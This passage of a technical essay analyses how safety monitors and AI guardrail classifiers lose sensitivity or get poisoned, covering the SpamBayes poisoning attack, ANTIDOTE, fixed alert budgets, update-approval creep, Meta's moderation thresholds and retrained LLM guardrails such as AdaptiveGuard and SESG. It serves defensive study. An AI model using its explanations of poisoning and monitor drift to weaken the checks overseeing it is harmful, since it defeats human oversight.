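In the 2009 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on simulated traffic. They had six months of real data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Using simulated traffic makes the results less realistic. An operator whose real traffic changes this much may also be unable to distinguish poisoning from ordinary drift.

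Drift alarms do not necessarily reveal poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning on detectors that keep learning from the traffic of internet-connected devices. When the attack changed training labels, the drift alarms showed no clear overlap with the altered samples. The presence or absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence of whether poisoning occurred. The alarm may also learn from poisoned data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks designed for a malware classifier work differently against the drift detector beside it.

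### A threshold that is harder to move

Rubinstein and colleagues also gave the name ANTIDOTE to their defence, which keeps the general design of the PCA detector but replaces the statistics that extreme values can easily distort. It measures spread by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median, instead of by variance. It also computes the threshold from medians, combined with an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

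If an attacker supplies 5% of the scores and makes them all very high, the median rises only to the 52.6th percentile of the honest scores. The mean can move much farther. A threshold set directly at the 99th percentile is the most vulnerable, because the attacker now supplies all of the top 1% of scores. ANTIDOTE avoids this by using medians to estimate the middle and spread of the data, then calculating from those estimates where the upper tail should begin.

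Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE's model, while moderate amounts made the original detector perform little differently from random guessing. Without poisoning, the two detectors performed about equally well. ANTIDOTE also protected nearly all routes through the network. It recalculates its threshold from new training data, so it is an example of a self-adjusting threshold that is hard to poison.

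This robust method keeps the false alarm rate on target only if the distribution it assumes fits the real data. The researchers chose a Laplace distribution because the detector's errors had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, but other traffic may need a different one. Medians also change little in response to any minority of the data, hostile or not, so a legitimate new use of the service could keep causing false alarms until it became common.

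### Detectors for industrial equipment

Neural networks seemed at first to resist gradual poisoning better. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied autoencoders, networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained on normal sensor readings reconstructs similar readings well, so a large error suggests an attack. The paper's detector regularly retrained on readings that had raised no alarm.

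In Kravchik and Shabtai's study, the attacker controlled one or more sensors and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. On synthetic data, poisoning could hide some attacks, but only those of certain types and sizes. On data from a water treatment testbed, it failed to hide any of the ten relevant attacks. The researchers concluded that detectors for physical systems were more robust than those for images or malware.

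Their later work weakens that conclusion. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to more datasets and a simulated chemical plant, and showed that poisoning could be effective. The simulated plant was harder to poison than recorded data because its controller reacted to the false readings, which could make the poisoning easier to notice or spoil its effect.

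Physical laws link the pressure, flow and water level in a plant, so a false reading has to agree with many true ones to go unnoticed. A guardrail has less of this protection because a prompt has no such links to other users' prompts. The evidence from industry is still limited. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that poisoning of these detectors has received much less direct study than evasion.

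### Poisoning a spam filter to block legitimate mail

An attacker may want a monitor to become stricter rather than more lenient. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed in simulated attacks that someone who controlled the text of 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, block legitimate mail. The attacker's messages were all correctly labeled as spam, so checking labels would not have revealed the attack.

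SpamBayes gives each word a score based on where it has appeared. Leaving aside a correction for rare words, the score is

$$\frac{s}{s+h},$$

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose a word appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and ten of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.17, which counts in a message's favour. If 101 more spam messages contain it, the score rises to 0.69, which counts against the message.

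The attack messages were very long and full of ordinary words, so they changed the scores of thousands of words at once. In the test with 10,000 training messages, 101 such messages caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point.

The 1% figure understates the attacker's contribution. At 2% of the mail, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages combined. A limit on each sender's share of messages would not have exposed this, but a limit on length would have, so any cap on an attacker's share has to count whatever gives the attacker influence.

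A narrower version of the attack was designed to block a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The filter changed its classification of 12 of 20 target messages (60%) when the mailbox of 5,000 contained 300 attack messages and the attacker could guess 30% of the target's words. With so few targets, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

One of the two defences Nelson and colleagues tried, called Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter with and without each new message and compares the errors on a separate set of mail. If a message adds too many errors, the defence leaves it out of the training data. Each broad attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The defence therefore rejected every broad attack message and none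 of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

The defense could not identify the messages aimed at a single target, because they would do damage only when the target arrived, and the comparison set contained nothing like the target. A test on a fixed reference set has the same weakness, since it can detect damage only to the kinds of items the set includes.

The other defence was a self-adjusting threshold. SpamBayes normally uses two fixed thresholds, 0.15 and 0.9, and labels messages that score between them "unsure". Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. They reasoned that poisoning would raise the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so higher thresholds could still separate them.

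With this change, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, though it was unsure about a moderate amount. But even with only 1% of the training mail poisoned, it was also unsure about almost all spam. The adapted thresholds therefore removed most of the filter's usefulness, because a user would have to read most of the spam or risk losing legitimate messages in the same folder.

The choice of cut-offs accounts for some of this. The researchers placed the upper one where 90% or 95% of the errors would be missed spam, which strongly favours legitimate mail. Different cut-offs might have caught more spam but raised more false alarms. However, no cut-offs could have undone the damage to the word scores.

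### Whether poisoning happens in practice

Well before the SpamBayes study, spam filter companies disagreed about whether poisoning worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that each company's answer suited the product it sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters did not rely on word statistics, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, whose filter did, said that poisoning had little or no effect, although it acknowledged that spammers tried it very often. Graham-Cumming also had a stake, as a member of the project behind POPFile, another statistical filter.

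Most of the published tests in this dispute added innocent words to a spam message to get that message delivered. This is evasion, not poisoning, because it leaves the filter unchanged. A 2004 study did poison the training data, and the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. A 2005 study found that retraining defeated the attacks it examined even when some of the new training data were poisoned.

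Graham-Cumming added an experiment with a filter that trained itself on its own verdicts. The attacker needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, about 3,400 for each. Removing rarely seen words from the filter's records, or not training on every verdict, would have stopped the attack. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable."

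The SpamBayes results two years later make it hard to call poisoning "impractical" in general, since about 100 messages were enough to ruin a filter trained on 10,000. But the two experiments had different aims, and making a filter block legitimate mail may be much easier than making it deliver spam. Nelson and colleagues also worked with stored mail, so their study does not show that anyone had used such an attack on a live filter.

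Bursztein's account of false reports to Gmail is still the best evidence from a live service. It documents attempted attacks but no successful ones. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack would barely show in a monitor's error rates, and companies have little reason to publicise one.

Some modern guardrails now train on attacks found in use, which has revived the question. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that a very small amount of poisoned data can degrade a guardrail classifier that retrains on newly seen attacks. Ming and colleagues have used live traffic to update the guardrail at Sangfor since April 2026. A separate validation step adjusts each batch of training data before the guardrail learns from it, and people spend about two hours on each new threat.

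## Slow loss of sensitivity through many small changes

A monitor can become too lenient even if nobody attacks it and every report it receives is true. This can happen because the operator caps the number of alarms, because people notice false alarms more than misses, or because each new version is slightly worse than the one before.

### A fixed alert budget

Reviewers can check only so many alarms a day, so an operator may fix the share of traffic that the monitor flags and let the threshold move to keep it there. If the budget is a share *b* of all traffic, and a larger share π is harmful, then

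$$\text{sensitivity}\le\frac{b}{\pi}.$$

If a monitor can flag only 1% of messages and 4% are harmful, it catches at most a quarter of the harmful ones, even if it scores every harmful message above every harmless one.

A real monitor does worse because it uses part of its alarm budget on false alarms. The example monitor in the table has a budget of 100 alarms per 10,000 messages. The table assumes that its sensitivity and false alarm rate both fall evenly to zero as the threshold rises from 0.9 to 1.

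| Harmful messages | Best possible sensitivity | Example monitor's sensitivity | Correct alarms out of 100 | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 63% | 31 | 19 |
| 100 | 100% | 55% | 55 | 45 |
| 200 | 50% | 35% | 71 | 129 |
| 400 | 25% | 21% | 83 | 317 |

The monitor seems to the reviewers to be improving, because the share of correct alarms rises from 31% to 83% while their workload stays the same. Meanwhile, the number of misses grows almost seventeenfold. The change can also be gradual. If the harmful share of traffic grows by 3% a week, it takes about 47 weeks to rise from 1% to 4%, and no single week stands out.

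When harm becomes rarer, the same alarm budget makes the monitor too strict. If only ten messages were harmful, it would still raise 100 alarms, and about 93 of them would be false.

A safer design limits the number of reviews instead of the number of alarms. The threshold stays fixed, reviewers check a random sample of the alarms, and a rising alarm count shows that something has changed. However, more false alarms go uncorrected, which matters if the monitor blocks what it flags.

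### Complaints that come mostly from one side

Another plausible rule raises the threshold by one step for every false alarm that someone notices, and lowers it by one step for every miss that someone notices. The threshold settles when the two kinds of noticed error are equally common. Suppose people notice 90% of false alarms, because senders complain when the monitor blocks their messages, but only 5% of misses. With *F* false alarms and *M* misses, the balance is

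$$0.9\,F=0.05\,M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M=18\,F.$$

The rule therefore settles at 18 misses for every false alarm. For the example monitor, that ratio occurs at a threshold of about 0.995, under the same assumption about thresholds above 0.9. The monitor then raises about three false alarms and misses 48 of the 50 harmful messages. The operator hears of two or three errors of each kind, so the system looks well balanced.

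Most of this failure occurs because people notice one kind of error more often than the other. But even if they noticed every error, the rule would settle near 0.94, with about 31 misses and 31 false alarms, and would catch 19 of the 50 harmful messages. Sensitivity would still be low because the rule gives a miss no more weight than a false alarm.

An operator who estimates how often people notice each kind of error can correct for the difference by counting each noticed miss as 18 misses. But any error in the estimate carries over into the correction. If people actually notice 2% of misses instead of the estimated 5%, the corrected rule still settles at 2.5 misses per false alarm.

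Operators also decide which complaints to act on. In its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, described a case in which a user's complaint about a false alarm had no effect. Meta's systems had removed an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. They automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers had given a high confidence score that the video broke the rules. Meta reversed the removal only after the Board selected the case.

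Complaints about possible misses can also be dismissed automatically. In a decision about three other posts, the Oversight Board reported that users had asked Meta to remove the posts, and that Meta closed their appeals after an automated assessment, without human review. The Board agreed with Meta that the posts broke no rule, so they were not misses. But if a classifier screens appeals against its own decisions, the operator is least likely to learn about the errors the classifier makes most confidently.

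### Margins that add up

A monitor can also lose sensitivity through a series of small updates that each pass a test. Suppose an operator accepts a new version if its sensitivity is at most one percentage point lower than the previous version's. Starting from 90%, twenty such updates can lower sensitivity to 70%, which triples the share of harmful messages the monitor misses from 10% to 30%. If the operator instead compares each new version with the original, sensitivity stays at 89% or higher, however many updates there are.

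Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. One trial may show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial may show that drug C is not much worse than drug B, although nobody has compared C with A or a placebo. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the limit on how much worse a new drug may be at least partly on the older drug's original placebo trials.

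Medical devices have a similar problem, called predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test for the origin of tumours that US regulators cleared in 2008 because it was similar to software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders. They had cleared that software because it was similar to a kit that screens for illicit drugs.

### Approval policies for medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in medical software when the manufacturer proposes a series of updates and a preset policy determines which ones it can release. They judge each version on several measures, such as sensitivity and specificity. If $m_k(f)$ is the value of measure *k* for the current version *f*, a new version *f′* is acceptable when

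$$m_k(f')\ge m_k(f)-\epsilon_k\ \text{ for every }k,\qquad m_k(f')>m_k(f)\ \text{ for at least one }k.$$

The new version may therefore be slightly worse on some measures if it is better on at least one. In the simulations, the margin ε was five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

Feng and colleagues compared three simple policies with two that control errors over time. "Blind" approves every new version. "Reset" tests each new version against the latest approved one, and "Baseline" tests it against the original, both at a 5% significance level.

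The BAC ("bad approval count") policy requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It runs the tests from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each new set of tests uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again once those tests leave the window. A variant, BABR, gains extra allowance whenever a new version proves better than an earlier benchmark.

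Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one 200-step simulation, every proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so each proposal was acceptable compared with its predecessor but the series got steadily worse. In another simulation, of 100 steps, proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. In a third, the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset for 40 steps.

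| Policy | Final sensitivity, gradual decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs | Average sensitivity, growing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | no better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Under gradual decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost 7.3 points of sensitivity. It also lost 6.8 points of specificity, which would mean about 680 extra false alarms per 10,000 messages in the example. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost roughly a point of sensitivity.

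Comparing a proposed update only with the original monitor can let through updates that undo later improvements. In the simulation with ups and downs, Baseline approved 42 updates, including many that undid earlier gains, because a version much worse than the current one could still outperform a weak original. BAC and BABR kept those gains because they also compared each proposal with the better versions approved later. Reset, the simplest policy, did slightly better than both.

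On the growing dataset, retraining nearly always helped, so caution delayed improvement and led to more misses in the meantime. Blind approval averaged 92.2% sensitivity over the period, compared with 82.5% for BAC, though all the updating policies ended at about 95%.

These results assume that the population stays the same, but drift is the usual reason for adjusting a monitor. When Feng and colleagues simulated traffic in which the better of two versions kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the version that never changed. A version that looked better on recent data was often worse by the time it was used. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), handles changing populations by assuming a limit on how much the data can change between consecutive batches. This limits the damage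 from any one step, but many small steps in the same direction can still add up.

### Why a higher threshold can pass

Feng and colleagues intended their definition to encourage updates that improve the overall trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. But it also accepts a version that differs only in having a slightly higher threshold. Raising the threshold only turns alarms into passes, so specificity cannot fall and will almost always rise a little. With that improvement, the new version qualifies as long as the loss of sensitivity stays within the margin.

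In the message example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.8125 lowers sensitivity from 80% to about 77.5% and raises specificity from 98.0% to about 98.2%. This update is acceptable with a margin of five points. Eight such steps raise the threshold to 0.9 and lower sensitivity to 60%. Under Reset, every step is acceptable because it is compared with the previous one, but under Baseline the series has to stop when sensitivity reaches 75%.

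An operator can close this gap by setting the two margins separately. A sensitivity margin of zero rules out any threshold increase that lowers sensitivity. But it also rules out an update with slightly lower sensitivity and far fewer false alarms, even if most people would prefer it. A fixed minimum for sensitivity allows such trades and still limits the total loss of sensitivity.

### Small updates are the hardest to judge

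Small updates are also the most likely to look better by chance. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) studied a common rule that accepts any change, such as a new threshold or a retrained model, if it improves the score on validation data. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. The share was 38% to 64% when the apparent gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when it was more than two points. These figures include ties, so not all of these changes did harm.

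Much of the problem comes from using the same data to choose the best of many candidates and to measure its gain. Sunaryono instead chooses an update using two-thirds of the data and tests it on the remaining third, rotating until each third has been used for testing. The update is accepted only if a conservative estimate of its gain exceeds a minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection.

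Operators can also mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a simulation in which an update lowered the score for one of 32 groups by 2.2 points, exceeding the two-point tolerance. A rule that released the update unless it detected a significant loss released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required proof that the loss was within the tolerance.

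That update was only just over the limit, so releasing it would do little damage. But Zhang and colleagues also consider an update with a loss of 20 points, a tolerance of five and a standard error of ten. The first rule would still release this update 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the second.

The first rule is easier to pass when an operator has less data, which is a serious problem when harm is rare. If the old and new versions of the example monitor are each tested on a different set of 50 harmful messages, measured sensitivity has to fall by about 13 percentage points before the loss is statistically significant. Testing both versions on the same messages helps, because most of the verdicts will match.

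Requiring proof can block updates that improve average accuracy, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests on images of handwritten digits. The stricter rule kept the old model every time because there was too little data to prove that no group had lost too much. A one-point margin is hard to check. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within one point takes about 3,500 labelled harmful messages, which at the example's rate of harm means finding every harmful message among about 700,000.

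Errors also accumulate over many tests. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad updates passes is 64%. BAC limits bad approvals within each window but not over the monitor's lifetime, so it would permit an average of two or three bad approvals over 200 steps.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) avoids this by making the test for approving each update stricter than the last. It studies AI agents that analyse data and make decisions such as whether to launch a product feature. The permitted chance of wrongly approving update number *r* is proportional to $1/r^2$, so the total stays below a fixed limit however many updates there are. By the twentieth update, it is 1/400 of the chance permitted for the first. In two examples with a target error rate of 5%, the agents' error rates reached 9.8%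 and 18.3% without this procedure, but at most 4.5% and 4.4% with it. The agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates could have given them.

The method works partly because Sun and colleagues can simulate as many new test cases as they need, with known answers. An operator can't simulate future harmful messages as reliably and may have to reuse the same labelled set. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) developed corrections for repeated use of one test set in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Their procedures account for the similarity between successive versions, which lets them approve more good updates than earlier methods did.

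### Who moves thresholds on social media

People at Meta have changed its thresholds in both directions. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal story by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and a colleague, reported that managers tightened the automatic filters. When the comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, Meta tightened the filters again for that region alone.

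A December 2023 letter to Meta from Senator Warren's office repeats the figures from the newspaper's report. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only if its system rated it at least 80% likely to break the rules. The company cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

If those percentages were accurate probabilities, hiding comments at 80% would make sense when a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, and hiding them at 25% when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. The change in threshold would then imply a twelvefold increase in how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. But the percentages may have been out of date during the surge. If the odds that a comment was hateful had risen twelvefold and the scores did not reflect this, the lower threshold would have been right even with no change in how bad each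 error was. The published figures do not show how much of the change either explanation could justify.

Meta also lowered the thresholds for automatically removing violent and graphic content from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board, this made misses less likely and wrongful removals more likely, a trade-off Meta had accepted for the sake of safety. To reduce the harm from mistakes, Meta did not apply the usual account penalties when it removed posts because they matched known videos. The Board thought this helped but was not enough to protect people documenting possible abuses. The measures were meant to be temporary, but Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds by 11 December, two months later.

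In January 2025, Meta's chief executive announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing content. He acknowledged that Meta would miss more harmful content in return for fewer wrongful removals. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting.

Later figures are consistent with that trade-off. Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*, a news summary, reports that removals fell from nearly 2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Meta said its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose to 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose to between 0.07% and 0.08%. Meta changed some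 content rules at the same time, so we cannot isolate the effect of the thresholds from these figures.

These cases show that the right direction for a threshold depends on a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does, which an update rule does not make. They are not evidence that automatic thresholds drift towards leniency. In October 2023, a fixed alert budget would have raised the thresholds as harmful content surged, while Meta's managers lowered them. The managers could also see what the system missed, because hateful comments are public. An operator whose guardrail screens private conversations would have much less evidence of misses. The January 2025 change is closer to the pattern of unequal complaints, since concern about wrongful removals led to a more lenient system, but Meta chose it openly and stated the trade-off.

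### When people become stricter instead

People sometimes grow stricter over time rather than more lenient. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) found that people often widen a category as examples of it become rare. In the first study, 21 participants each judged whether 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, were blue. When blue dots became rarer after the first 200, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning them about the change did not prevent this, nor did telling them to be consistent or paying them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed.

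The same thing happened with threatening faces and, in a task closer to content moderation, research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A monitor with a fixed alert budget also flags milder cases when serious ones are scarce.

Other studies have found the opposite, and feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical professionals looked for abnormal white blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20% during the test. When told after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, they showed little or no such change. Novices who started with feedback stayed reluctant even after it stopped.

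Lyu and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that the tendency to miss rare targets was more consistent than the tendency to widen a category. The widening was reliable for vague categories such as "blue", but weaker and less consistent when the right answer was clearer, as in deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

Both effects matter for a self-adjusting monitor, because its feedback often comes from reviewers' verdicts. In the message example at a threshold of 0.8, about 17% of the flagged messages are harmful, close to the lower share in the blood cell test. If reviewers widen their idea of harm, they will record fewer false alarms, and a rule that targets the false alarm rate will make the monitor stricter. If they become reluctant to call anything harmful, they will record more false alarms, and the rule will make the monitor more lenient. An operator can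 check for either shift by regularly mixing old items with agreed verdicts into the reviewers' work without telling them which ones they are.

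## What is lost when the classifier is retrained on live traffic

Many operators retrain the classifier itself on reviewers' verdicts and newly found attacks, instead of only moving its threshold. Retraining can catch more harm, but its effects are much harder to predict.

Raising the example monitor's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 changes 159 verdicts, all from alarm to pass, and the operator can list them in advance from the logged scores. Retraining gives every message a new score, so any verdict can change in either direction. A retrained classifier that still catches 40 of the 50 harmful messages may catch the same 40, or it may catch all ten it used to miss and miss ten it used to catch. Sensitivity is 80% in both cases, so to tell them apart the operator has to compare verdicts message by message and count the negative flips, which are messages the old version got right and the new one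 gets wrong.

### Forgetting and replay

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a model loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data. The same weights handle old and new threats, and training changes them only to reduce errors on the training examples. If those examples are all about gambling, nothing in training discourages a change that ruins the detection of weapons requests.

Studies of retrained guardrails usually report F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms. With *H* harmful items caught, *F* false alarms and *M* misses,

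$$F_1=\frac{2H}{2H+F+M}.$$

A perfect monitor has an F1 score of 100%. F1 depends heavily on how common harm is in the test. At a threshold of 0.8, the example monitor scores only 28% because it raises 199 false alarms while catching 40 harmful messages. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same monitor would score 88%.

The guardrail at Sangfor Technologies shows mild forgetting. In one update, Ming and colleagues trained it to detect false claims about which country a territory belongs to. Its F1 on that threat rose from 25% to 99%, but its F1 on attacks that rewrite a harmful request as formal logic fell from 78% to 71%. That test set contains only harmful prompts, so the lower F1 means that sensitivity dropped from 64% to 55%. The guardrail had never been trained specifically on these attacks, so the ability it partly lost had come from other data.

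The usual remedy is to replay old examples in each new round of training. Replay protects only the abilities that those examples exercise, so it does little to protect skills like this one. Each round also takes more compute as the store of examples grows. If the correct verdict on some kind of message has changed, the old examples still train the classifier to give the previous verdict.

Another approach is to change fewer weights, or none, as in *LiSA*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

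### AdaptiveGuard's quick updates

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard, a small language model with 137 million parameters, to learn from new attacks. It measures how far each prompt lies from its training data and treats the most distant prompts as unfamiliar. An unfamiliar prompt triggers a LoRA update.

The researchers tested AdaptiveGuard on ten kinds of jailbreak, feeding it one prompt at a time and checking its detection on 50 others of the same kind. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates and a maximum of 38. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, took a median of four. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 on familiar prompts was still 85%, having varied by no more than 0.4 points, while LlamaGuard-8B's was 80%.

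These F1 scores are less impressive than they look. The test set of familiar prompts had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score 80.3%, if F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect. When Yang and colleagues updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, it caught every attack prompt and scored 80.0% or 80.1% on familiar prompts for all ten attacks. A guardrail that had learned to flag nearly everything would produce these results, and the updates could easily have taught it to do so because they used only attack prompts.

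LoRA clearly did better, but an F1 of 85% on this test could mean a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70%, or a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 29%. The stable score is evidence against a sudden collapse, but separate figures for misses and false alarms would show whether the guardrail had become stricter.

In their main tests, Yang and colleagues also restarted AdaptiveGuard from its original state before each kind of attack, so forgetting could not build up. In another test, one copy learned all ten attacks in turn and caught 98% to 100% of the test prompts on average, depending on when training stopped. But the researchers tested this copy on each attack just after it had learned that attack, and did not report whether it still caught the first attack after learning the tenth.

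Live traffic would also trigger many unnecessary updates. The reported precision implies that AdaptiveGuard misclassified about 33 of the 954 familiar prompts as unfamiliar. At that rate, about 350 of the example monitor's 10,000 messages would trigger an unnecessary update, seven times the number of harmful messages. Someone would need to label these messages before the guardrail trained on them, or it might learn to block ordinary users.

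Some new threats trigger no updates. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats from Sangfor's traffic. It never adapted to two kinds of misinformation, because their wording looked ordinary, and its F1 scores on them stayed at 19% and 70%. Ming and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but this weakness follows from AdaptiveGuard's design.

### Six updates at Sangfor

The rival system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), is now the main way of updating Sangfor's guardrail. Each round has five steps:

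1. Staff confirm a new threat and describe it, with at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
2. Several language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours.
3. Automated checks look for faulty labels and gaps. The deployed guardrail then judges each example eight times. SESG keeps every example that the guardrail ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. This step takes about three hours.
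4. SESG trains a new guardrail from the base model on all the data it has kept so far, which takes about six hours.
5. SESG releases the new version if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, SESG generates new data. In other cases, it adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which takes about eight hours.

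A round therefore takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. People act only to confirm the threat and to take over if SESG fails twice. Ming and colleagues also mention a release review but do not explain what it involves. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, for which the language models wrote poor examples.

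Ming and colleagues describe six of these rounds in detail. The table shows F1 in percent for the original guardrail (v0) and the six versions that followed.

| Test | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting (trained from v1) | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation (from v2) | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
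| Gambling (from v4) | 52.4 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Mathematical disguise (from v6) | 58.0 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 97.0 |
| Aegis, general test | 86.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| OpenAI moderation, general test | 77.0 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |

These results are good evidence that full replay works over six rounds. The score on the first threat learned ended within half a point of its initial value, and none of the six general tests ended more than a quarter of a point below its starting score. The gambling update lowered the OpenAI test score by four points, which the next version recovered.

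The reinforcement learning stage for v5 raised F1 on all five threats learned so far, but lowered it from 73.2% to 68.7% on requests disguised as mathematics, a threat that was not added to the system until the next round. SESG's release test therefore could not have caught this loss. The test also compares each version only with the previous one, so losses of up to five points could add up over several rounds, although they did not here.

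### Where SESG judges itself

SESG also has a self-adjusting threshold, which it uses to find kinds of harm that no one has reported. It measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest training examples. It selects conversations for which this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training data, and shows them to staff in groups of at least 30.

SESG recomputes this threshold in every round, so a category stops looking new once it is in the training data. But a category can be in the training data with the wrong labels. Similar conversations would then look familiar, and the search would be unlikely to find the ones the classifier misses as a result. A second search that used the original training data as a fixed reference could still find them.

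The deployed guardrail helps choose its own training data, which is useful because it directs training towards the guardrail's mistakes. In the gambling and role-play rounds, however, keeping only the difficult examples lowered F1 by eight to nine points, so the easy ones mattered too. The guardrail doesn't set the labels, which limits the risk that retraining will reinforce its errors.

However, the selection can concentrate labelling errors. Suppose that 80 of the 4,000 new examples have wrong labels that the automated checks miss, and that the guardrail classifies all 80 correctly. Because its outputs differ from the labels, SESG counts these examples as difficult and keeps them all. In the role-play round, which kept 2,235 examples, this would have raised the share of wrong labels from 2% to 3.6%.

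### What Sangfor has not tested

A threat counts as closed when the guardrail passes a test Sangfor built. The tests contain real traffic, but Sangfor collected it largely from the guardrail's mistakes, so the starting scores are worse than they would be on typical traffic. Harmful prompts also make up about half or more of each test set. Ming and colleagues do not report how many harmful prompts the guardrail misses in live use, or whether customers now see more false alarms.

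The count of 15 threats includes only those that someone noticed. Ming and colleagues argue that human confirmation makes the system hard to poison, but they did not test this with an attack. They released nine of their test sets, so outsiders can test other guardrails on the same threats. Checking SESG itself would require access to Sangfor's traffic and training data.

### Learning from earlier verdicts

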